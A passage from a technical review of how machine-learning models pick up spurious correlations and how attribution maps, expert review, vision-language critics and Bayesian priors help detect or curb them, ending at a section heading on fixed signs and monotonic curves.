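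Neural networks are harder to interpret because their gradients change from one input to another. For example, a word might raise a classifier's score from 0 to 5, and so its probability from 0.5 to 0.993. The probability has almost stopped rising at a score of 5, and its gradient is about 38 times smaller than at 0, so a plain gradient map would make the decisive word look unimportant. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input and multiplying the average by the change in the input. It attributes 0.493 to the word, which is the whole rise in probability. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine the last internal maps of an image network into a rough heat map.

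Perturbation methods change or delete parts of the input and record how the output changes. SHAP, the best known, averages the change in output from adding a feature over the possible sets of other features already present. If the output for an empty text is zero, the two words in the attention example get SHAP values of about −2.16 and 2.75. The word with an attention weight of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.09 gets the negative value, because adding it draws attention away from the other word. Its attention weight, contribution and SHAP value are all correct, but someone who reads only one of them could easily get the wrong idea.

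In 2019, Serrano and Smith tested attention by removing words in order of importance and counting how many removals it took to flip the prediction. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. In the example above, that product is the contribution, 0.09 or 0.5. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

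### Explanations tested on planted artefacts

In one well-known success for such methods, the attribution method LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But viewers could recognise the error in that heat map because they already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for.

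They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class of training image. In the hand X-rays, where the network had to estimate the stage of bone development, every image of a child before puberty got the tag. The link between cue and class held throughout the altered training source, so this is evidence about systematic correlations. They then added the cue to images from other classes. They counted a network as a spurious model if it switched its prediction to the cue's class for more than 85 per cent of these images. Normal models switched for fewer than 10 per cent with every cue.

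Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They compared the maps by visual similarity, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. When the image contained the tag, the spurious models' maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So someone who already suspected that a model relied on the tag could use the maps to confirm it. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blur.

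The maps also highlighted the tag when the network was ignoring it. For normal models, the similarity to the tag-only map was still between 0.41 and 0.81. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly more similar to the tag-only map for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). Someone who inferred from a highlighted tag that the model used it would often have been wrong.

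A user who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On those images, Guided Backprop gave moderately or highly similar maps for normal and spurious models. The other three methods gave maps that did differ, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a difference between two maps doesn't identify a defect, and a developer with one trained model has no normal model to compare it with.

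The second kind of explanation was TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the spurious cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the attributions. When the user tested only clinical concepts, the results for normal and spurious models were statistically indistinguishable. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. For an image with the cue, more of the top-ranked images also had the cue if the model was spurious than if it was normal, but the user again has to choose an image with the cue.

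Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had received a warning about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
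|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model, although SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating by a point, from a recommendation to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV rejected it. All the spurious models relied heavily on their cue, and a chance match that affects only a few predictions would be harder to spot.

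Sparse autoencoders may help researchers find a cue that nobody thought to test, since it may appear in their long list of features. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, doubt that these features are stable enough for debugging. The features depend on the autoencoder's training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

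Features can also be hard to name. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes a translation masculine could then represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that source can show which. The systematic correlation in the data thus makes the explanation ambiguous too. Researchers could test whether autoencoders are better than heat maps at detection by repeating the tag experiment with autoencoders and giving the list of features to people who don't know about the tag.

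### Two networks and 250 diffraction patterns

In a paper published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, is in each of two crystal forms, or phases. The networks' input is an X-ray diffraction pattern, an image of how a sample scatters X-rays. The useful signal is in the Bragg reflections, bright features whose positions depend on the spacing of the atoms.

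Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes two networks that were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. One was then trained on simulated diffraction patterns, and finally both were trained on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and "attention maps" then showed that the network trained without simulations was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other focused on the Bragg reflections.

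The accuracy suggests that the model used a systematic cue in the background, even though 250 patterns are few and the word "noise" implies chance. If the conventional tests used independent held-out patterns, a chance match with pixel noise would have failed on them, so the background must have carried real information about the phases in that source. It might, for example, have changed with the conditions under which the researchers recorded each pattern. Chance could still explain the accuracy if the held-out patterns were not independent. Diffraction experiments often record long series of nearly identical patterns, and if a random split puts neighbours on both sides, the held-out patterns partly repeat the training noise. Radar Digital does not report how the researchers split the data, so the study can't count as evidence about chance correlations.

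Work on other materials makes a systematic cue plausible. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) trained networks on simulated patterns with added noise and tested them on two experimental collections. Each version did best on the collection whose noise resembled its training noise. Replacing the full pattern with a list of its peaks, which discards most of the background, reduced the error further on one collection. For the titanium alloy, *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V Using Computer Vision* had already trained networks on 3,008 patterns and tested one on a separate set of 1,100. Its estimates were typically within 1.6 percentage points of those from conventional methods. A separate set is a better check than a random split, but it can't reveal a cue that the training and test sets share. Yue,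 Mehdi and colleagues had also already generated artificial patterns for the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

The robustness tests matter as much as the maps here, because a heat map that highlights bright peaks can be misleading. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that classifies crystals and averaged the attributions for each class over correctly classified patterns. The averages clustered by crystal similarity, which the paper says suggests that the network uses physical features rather than artefacts of the data set. But in the tag experiment, attributions often fell on a conspicuous object that the network ignored. Maps that only traced the peaks would probably form the same clusters, because similar crystals have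 similar peaks. Leaving out the misclassified patterns also removes the cases in which an artefact was most likely to have caused an error.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real feature as background. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Grad-CAM highlighted only small areas of a difficult pattern, including one close to a bright spot but not on it, so the network seemed to be using the background. The researchers overlaid the patterns of the two candidate materials, drew every spot equally bright, and found that the area did contain spots, in almost the same place in both patterns. They needed knowledge of the crystals to think of that check. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes training attention for this kind of data, warns that a misleading attribution "actively misdirects" the theory scientists then build.

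### Training that steers attention

If attention falls on the wrong words, a developer can try to move it. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and a newer relative, DeBERTa, to classify texts while matching their attention to human rationales, the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. In "I hate this movie", the marked word might be "hate". The loss is

L = L(classification) + λ L(attention)

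where the second term measures the gap between the model's attention and the marked words. As a control, they also steered attention towards randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible.

The random words often helped about as much as the human ones. Steering improved accuracy most with small training sets, such as 100 examples, both on the original source and on others. But SHAP values did not follow the changes in attention, which suggests that moving the attention did not directly change what the models relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the benefit comes from noise that steering adds to training.

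In one experiment, they shuffled the labels so that any match between words and labels was due to chance. Without steering, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Steering curbed the overfitting, so it seems to work partly as ordinary regularisation, which doesn't depend on directing the model to the right words.

The results were different for a strong systematic cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of 500 film reviews, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. They tested the models on reviews with the same cue, with the cue reversed and with ordinary punctuation. Human rationales reduced the models' sensitivity to strong cues more than random words did. Neither the rationales nor the random words included the planted punctuation, so the advantage can't come only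 from drawing attention away from it. The words people marked presumably gave the models something better to use.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) uses attention to separate a cue from the object before an image network mixes them. Many image networks end by averaging each internal feature map over all its positions. If a map has a value of 6 at the object, 4 at the cue and 0 elsewhere, the average combines the two, and any later weight on that average scales both. Chew and Wang replace the average with a weighted sum, Σ aA, where A is the value at each position and a is an attention weight computed for that image. With weights of 1 on the object and 0 on the cue, the sum is 6 and includes nothing from the cue.

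They tested this on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The network has to name the object, but in the training data the digit usually predicts the answer. To measure how much the network relied on each part, they replaced the object with one from another image, recorded how much the output changed, and did the same for the digit. The object's share of the total change was 70 per cent for an ordinary network. Retraining only the final weights on balanced data, in which the digit no longer predicted the label, raised the share to 82 per cent. Retraining an attention module along with the final weights raised it to 95 per cent, about the same as for a network whose training data never had a predictive digit.

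The method depends on the cue and the object being in different places, as they are in these images. It also needs balanced data, so someone has to know the cue beforehand or collect data in which the cue and the object happen not to be correlated. Balancing doesn't prevent chance correlations, and the attention module could pick up new ones because it fits many parameters to a small set of images.

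### Hundreds of small weights

Heat maps work well for tags, snow and punctuation because each is a single cue in a definite place, but the damage from chance correlations is often spread across many features. If one of the 900 independent features in the earlier least-squares model, trained on 1,000 examples, is a core feature with a true weight of 1, the other 899 still get chance weights of about 0.1. In a chart of average attributions, the core feature's bar is about ten times as long as a typical irrelevant feature's bar and about three times as long as the longest irrelevant one.

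The chart is accurate for each feature, but it doesn't show the irrelevant features' combined effect. Their squared chance weights add up to about 9, so together they account for roughly 90 per cent of the variance in the model's output. Many displays show only the top ten features, which would hide nearly all of this effect. Adding up the small attributions would reveal their total weight, though the developer would still have to know which features were irrelevant. An image network that responds to faint noise across a whole picture poses the same problem, because no part of its heat map stands out.

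Even a perfect map of a single feature could not show that the feature matched the outcome by chance. An attribution depends on the trained model and the input, and different training histories can produce the same weight. In the film-review example, "unwatchable" and an irrelevant word each appear in three negative reviews and get the same weight, so they get equal attributions in a new review that contains both. Ranking the training reviews by influence would identify the three behind each weight and show how little evidence there is, but the amount is the same for both words. To tell them apart, a developer needs more reviews that contain them or knowledge of what they mean.

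## Review by experts

Anyone who reads English can distinguish "unwatchable" from an irrelevant word with the same weight, but attributions don't show the difference. In expert review, someone who knows the subject uses this kind of knowledge to decide which of the features a model relies on make sense. Most evidence about how well this works concerns systematic correlations. Chance correlations are harder for reviewers to identify, because a feature that matched the outcome by luck can look as sensible as a real one.

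### What reviewers see and decide

For a linear model, the reviewer can read a list of features ranked by standardised weight. For a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, the reviewer looks at the curves. For a neural network, the reviewer usually sees a set of inputs with the influential words or regions highlighted.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a display for doctors in which each feature's curve would appear beside a histogram of how many patients have each value, several measures of the feature's importance, and links to medical reference pages. Error bars on the curves come from refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the training data. The histogram and error bars help with chance correlations because they show where a curve depends on only a few patients. Caruana and colleagues prefer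 to keep the curves in an order doctors know when there are fewer than about 50, but sort them by importance when there are thousands, because nobody can examine that many carefully.

In some reviews, experts also name the features they would use themselves. In a pilot study reported in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians named the three features that mattered most to their diagnosis of each patient. The researchers compared these with the top three from LIME, which they ran ten times because it relies on random samples. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the main features behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its errors.

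If a reviewer rejects a feature, the developer can delete it and retrain, change its weight by hand, correct the labels, collect different examples or abandon the model. If the developer deletes the feature and retrains, any correlated features can take over its role.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate model made of readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually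 went straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The correlation therefore came from treatment rather than chance. A model that used it would score better on held-out patients, but relying on that model could mean sending asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the same pattern, but the team could simply change the asthma weight to zero or a positive number. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but rejected them because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment.

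Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and its curves showed the asthma pattern again. In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. A doctor can remove or redraw such a curve, and removing one doesn't shift the average prediction because each curve averages zero over the training patients. If the developers instead deleted the asthma column and retrained, the model could learn part of the pattern from wheezing and other features that accompany asthma.

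*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes another systematic correlation, in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. A visit from a priest was a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The prediction would go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. Reviewers can catch features like these because each has a clear name and doctors already have firm beliefs about it.

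### Do reviewers notice bad features?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested reviewers with the wolf classifier mentioned earlier. To make snow a systematic cue, they trained the classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the regions LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

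The students could already have suspected the snow from the two errors, and they all saw the explanations second, so some of the change may come from taking another look. Ribeiro and colleagues also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether the highlights would have lowered trust in that too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a follow-up in which 242 participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. In one of its tests, people predicted worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

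In another experiment, which is closer to a feature review, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It learned to use words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier got 94 per cent of held-out posts right but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no machine-learning expertise to look at ten posts with explanations of the classifier's predictions and mark words for deletion, then retrained the model and gave it to new workers. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the workers had deleted about 200 words and the classifier did much better on the web pages. The header words were systematic cues, but some of the rarer deleted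 words may have matched the labels by chance.

A much larger trial had a worse result. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues there tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2023. Each clinician saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with a prediction from a reasonably accurate model and others with one from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

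| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73 per cent) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss in accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made no difference, even though the model's biases were systematic and the maps often showed them plainly. But the clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time, which is a different task from reviewing a model's features before anyone uses it.

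Expertise does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

Recent research on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. In a study of genetic syndromes, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning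 and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), incorrect predictions lowered clinicians' confidence more when they came with explanations, but the standard errors were large. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), one study found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

Some evidence also favours explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with predictions alone. The paper argues that explanations can help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even if they can't reliably reveal a spurious correlation. A scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), found that explanations sometimes help clinicians reject bad advice, but that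 clinicians sometimes come to rely on AI too much, particularly when explanations are very reassuring or time is short.

These experiments suggest that reviewers do best when they judge features and have reason to suspect a problem. In the hospital-tag study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who weren't warned didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. None of the studies planted a chance correlation and measured how often reviewers caught it.

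### When most of the features are irrelevant

Even a good reviewer can leave many irrelevant features in a model if most of the candidates are irrelevant. Suppose a model uses 300 features, of which 50 are real and 250 are irrelevant but matched the outcome by chance. The reviewer keeps 90 per cent of the real features and only 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. That leaves 45 real features and 25 irrelevant ones, so 36 per cent of the remaining features are irrelevant. To reduce that share to 10 per cent while keeping the same 45 real features, the reviewer could keep at most five of the 250 irrelevant ones, or 2 per cent.

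The table shows what happens if the developer adds another check. The error rates are assumptions, and the numbers of features are averages.

| Procedure | Real features kept | Irrelevant features kept | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| One reviewer | 45 | 25 | 36% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors, both must accept | 40.5 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 45 | 25 | 36% |
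| Test on fresh data, then one reviewer | 36 | 1.25 | 3% |

The test on fresh data is assumed to pass 80 per cent of the real features and 5 per cent of the irrelevant ones. A second reviewer from the same field probably falls between the two cases in the table, because both reviewers learned the same theories and will find many of the same irrelevant features plausible. In the newsgroup experiment, 174 of the 200 deleted words were each chosen by at least half of the workers. Ribeiro and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar correct models, but people can also agree because they share a mistake. A test on fresh data complements a reviewer better than a second reviewer does, because its result doesn't depend on how plausible a feature sounds.

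A developer could estimate a reviewer's error rate by adding decoys to the list. One way is to shuffle the values of some unused features, fit curves to them, and show these curves under the features' real names. These decoy curves are due to chance, so the share that the reviewer accepts indicates how much the review can be trusted. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a similar check, in which clinicians received shuffled explanations in ten cases without being told.

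### Plausible stories and surprising truths

The pneumonia model also shows how easily people can explain a pattern that may be due to chance. In its age curve, the risk of death jumps at 67 and 86, then drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably overfitting, because the data included very few patients over 95 and the error bars were wide enough to allow a flat line. Yet in a footnote they suggest that it might reflect "successful agers", rare people whose genes help them survive into old age. For the jump at 86, they suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model. They propose training on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

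Being able to explain a feature's weight is not evidence that the feature is real if reviewers could also have explained the opposite weight. This problem is worst in fields where almost any feature could matter. If a gene has a positive weight in a model of disease, a biologist can often find a pathway through which it causes harm, but might also have found a protective pathway if the weight were negative. Reviewers may be tempted to stop at an explanation because they can think of one in a minute, while collecting another sample can take years.

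Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the direction they expect for each effect before they see the weights. A chance weight is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the irrelevant features that a reviewer finds plausible will have the wrong sign. In the example with 300 features, rejecting these would reduce the number of irrelevant features accepted from 25 to about 12. If the reviewer always predicts the sign of the real features correctly, the irrelevant share of accepted features falls from 36 to 22 per cent.

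Reviewers can also reject features that are surprising but useful. In the pilot study of clinicians' top three features, the model correctly identified four low-risk patients, while most clinicians were right about only one. For one patient the clinicians misjudged, the model relied mainly on age and systolic blood pressure, and only two clinicians agreed with that choice. Removing features because clinicians disagreed with them might have made this model worse, though the study covered too few patients to be sure.

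Whether to remove a surprising feature also depends on how people will use the model. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. Doctors need a repaired version because their decisions change that care.

Developers can test whether a model relies on a suspicious feature. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for words and other cues in text. If a cue tends to appear with positive labels, the method finds training examples that contain the cue but have another label. It then checks whether the model predicts "positive" for them more often than for a control group without the cue. This works for a common systematic cue, but not for the rare word from the film-review example, which has no counterexamples because all three reviews containing it are positive.

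The test also has to include the cases where the feature does harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a hospital model that partly used the time since the last laboratory test as a sign of how worried the doctors were. Its risk scores could therefore fall just because the laboratory results were old. The developers had anticipated this systematic problem, but their offline test left out times when important measurements were missing, so it found only a minor effect. Records from actual use showed a much larger effect.

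### Cheaper review

Experts' time is expensive, so several methods try to make better use of a few judgements. Some reduce the number of features experts have to check. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, which checks a data set for risky properties before anyone trains a model. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), G-AUDIT ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks in one image collection.

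SLIM, a method by Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), reduces the number of images people have to label. It groups training images by their content and by the regions the model relies on, as shown by a heat map. A person looks at the most typical image in each group and says whether the model relies on the right region. An algorithm spreads these yes-or-no answers to similar images and removes those where the model probably relied on the wrong region. SLIM then uses the heat maps to separate the object in each remaining image from its surroundings, picks a subset of images in which objects appear against varied backgrounds, and retrains the model on that subset.

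This took 120 answers for the bird photographs, or 2.5 per cent of the training images, and 200 for the CelebA portraits, or 0.12 per cent. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6 to 89.1 per cent on the birds and from 47.7 to 89.4 per cent on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about five points on each. In the skin-cancer images, coloured patches usually accompany benign lesions, a systematic cue like those in the other two datasets. Worst-group accuracy on these images rose from 56.7 to 79.1 per cent, and average accuracy also improved.

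Xuan and colleagues also compared two labelling tasks, each done by 60 online workers. When workers judged whether the heat map was in the right place on the bird photographs, an average of 94.6 per cent gave the most common answer for an image. When workers labelled the spurious feature itself, the average was 81.9 per cent. The heat-map question is therefore less ambiguous, although workers can still agree on a wrong answer.

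SLIM can spread labelling errors because it applies each answer to many images. On CelebA, each answer covers about 800 images on average, so one mistake could affect hundreds. On the bird images, worst-group accuracy was 78.2 per cent with 60 answers instead of 120. Xuan and colleagues note that SLIM can miss cues such as colour or lighting, which don't occupy a particular region. SLIM also depends on heat maps, which in the hospital-tag experiment often highlighted a tag that the network wasn't using.

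SLIM could make chance correlations worse. It retrains on only 10 to 20 per cent of the original training images, and using a tenth of the data makes the largest chance correlation about three times as large. SLIM's results show that the benefit can outweigh this harm when a strong systematic cue is present, but a developer whose model has only chance correlations would be discarding data without any benefit.

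In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) label whether a known cue is present in a small set of images, find the autoencoder features that correlate most strongly with it, and switch those off without retraining the classifier. With 25 labelled images from each of four groups, this raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on skin images from 33.5 to 74.9 per cent. With an older network on the bird photographs, the method reached 41.2 per cent, compared with 58.4 for retraining the final layer on the same number of labels. Searching many features for the best match to 100 images also carries a small risk of picking some that correlate with the cue only by chance.

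### A vision-language model as critic

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) use an AI model that can interpret pictures and text to do most of the image-by-image review. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what a malignant skin lesion looks like. The method takes the images on which a small classifier is most confident, makes a heat map for each, and divides the highlighted area into regions. The AI model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, is first used as a critic to explain which regions are relevant to the class. It is then called again as a judge to turn each explanation into a yes or no. Further training penalises the classifier for using the rejected regions.

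Koebler and colleagues tested this on 1,000 knee X-rays in which hospital tags appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5 per cent of the arthritic ones. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. Training on equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy more but significantly reduced overall accuracy. The critic also improved results for the worst group on skin images with coloured bandages, which were a systematic cue like the hospital tags.

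The results depended heavily on the choice of critic. The table gives results for the knee X-rays, where verdict accuracy is the share of rejected regions that contained part of a tag.

| Critic and judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Eighteen people with a background in data science checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with its choice of regions in 88 per cent of cases. But verdict accuracy doesn't count tags that the critic failed to reject, and a plausible written argument may persuade people to overlook a mistake. GPT-5's perfect score on this simple cue suggests that the harder errors now lie in the heat maps and the experts' descriptions. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe what they have learned to recognise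 intuitively, and that core and spurious features don't always occupy separate regions.

A critic may also follow a bad description. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 language models medical cases with notes from clinicians. Expert notes made all 21 more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three, and deliberately misleading notes made all 21 less likely to. Diagnosis is a different task from judging heat maps, but a critic that relies on an expert's description of a class could similarly easily repeat a mistake in that description for every image of the class.

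Chance correlations pose a further difficulty because the method selects the images on which the classifier is most confident. This makes sense for a strong systematic cue, since 56 per cent of the knee X-rays chosen this way had a tag, compared with 25 per cent of a random sample. But in a linear classifier, chance features get their final weights from the examples nearest the decision boundary, where the model is least confident. If neural networks behave similarly, the critic would seldom see the images that gave those features their weight.

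## Building prior knowledge into the model as constraints

Experts usually review a model after training, when a feature that matched the labels by chance already has its weight. Developers can apply the same knowledge during training as a penalty, a fixed rule or a prior (an assumption about the weights made before seeing the data). Prior knowledge can distinguish features that get the same weight from the data alone, such as "unwatchable" and the irrelevant word in the film-review example.

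### Penalties as priors

Bayes' rule combines a prior with the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

Here p(w) is the prior probability of a set of weights w, p(data | w) is the probability of the observed outcomes given those weights, and the left side is the posterior, the probability of the weights after seeing the data. If the noise in the outcomes is normal with variance σ², taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the most probable weights minimise

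Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(2σ²) − ln p(w)

Suppose each weight has a normal (Gaussian) prior with mean zero and variance τ². Then −ln p(w) equals Σwⱼ²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σwⱼ²

which is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². A Laplace prior, whose density falls as e^(−|w|/b), contributes Σ|wⱼ|/b instead. Multiplying by σ² then gives

½ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (σ²/b) Σ|wⱼ|

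which is the lasso with λ = σ²/b.

Choosing λ therefore means guessing how large the true weights are. In the earlier example with 900 features, the noise variance was 1 and only one feature had a nonzero true weight, also equal to 1. The average squared true weight is 1/900, so the matching penalty is λ = 900, close to the best value of about 1,100.

The link between the lasso and a Laplace prior holds only for the single most probable set of weights, and the lasso's exact zeros come from choosing that set. Under a Laplace prior, the probability that a weight is exactly zero is zero, and averaging over the posterior doesn't produce exact zeros either.

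A prior can also differ between features and have a centre other than zero. Suppose the developer of the film-review model centres the prior for "unwatchable" on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the irrelevant word on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32. After each word has appeared in three negative reviews, their weights are −2.28 and −0.14. The reviews moved the first weight by only 0.28, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the developer chose the right centre.

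### Priors that expect most weights to be zero

A developer may know that few features matter without knowing which ones. The spike-and-slab prior encodes this by making each weight exactly zero with probability 1 − θ (the spike) and otherwise drawing it from a wide normal distribution (the slab).

When a standardised feature is fitted on its own to 1,000 examples with a noise variance of 1, chance errors in its weight have a standard deviation of 0.032. Suppose a spike-and-slab prior gives the weight a probability θ of 0.01 of being non-zero, and the slab has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the true weight is non-zero is then only about 4.5 per cent if the least-squares estimate is 0.10, but 96 per cent if it is 0.15. Averaging over the zero and non-zero cases shrinks the two estimates to 0.005 and 0.14. A normal prior with the same overall variance shrinks both by the same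 proportion, to 0.091 and 0.136. The spike-and-slab prior does well when real effects are few and large, but it would nearly erase a real effect of 0.10.

The horseshoe prior makes a similar assumption without exact zeros. Each weight is normal with a standard deviation of τhⱼ, where τ is common to all features and each hⱼ comes from a distribution with a very long tail. Most weights end up close to zero, while a few can stay large with almost no shrinkage. The spike-and-slab lasso replaces the spike with a narrow Laplace distribution and the slab with a wide one.

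Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, compared the spike-and-slab, the horseshoe and the spike-and-slab lasso on records of heart-surgery patients. They used more than 1,000 features to predict a blood measure of kidney injury in five groups of 163 to 265 patients. The spike-and-slab lasso had the lowest error on held-out patients in every group. The horseshoe did worse than the ordinary spike-and-slab in four groups and equally well in the fifth.

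These priors suit chance correlations because they demand stronger evidence from every feature. A systematic cue with a strong correlation easily meets that demand.

### Fixed signs, monotonic curves and bans

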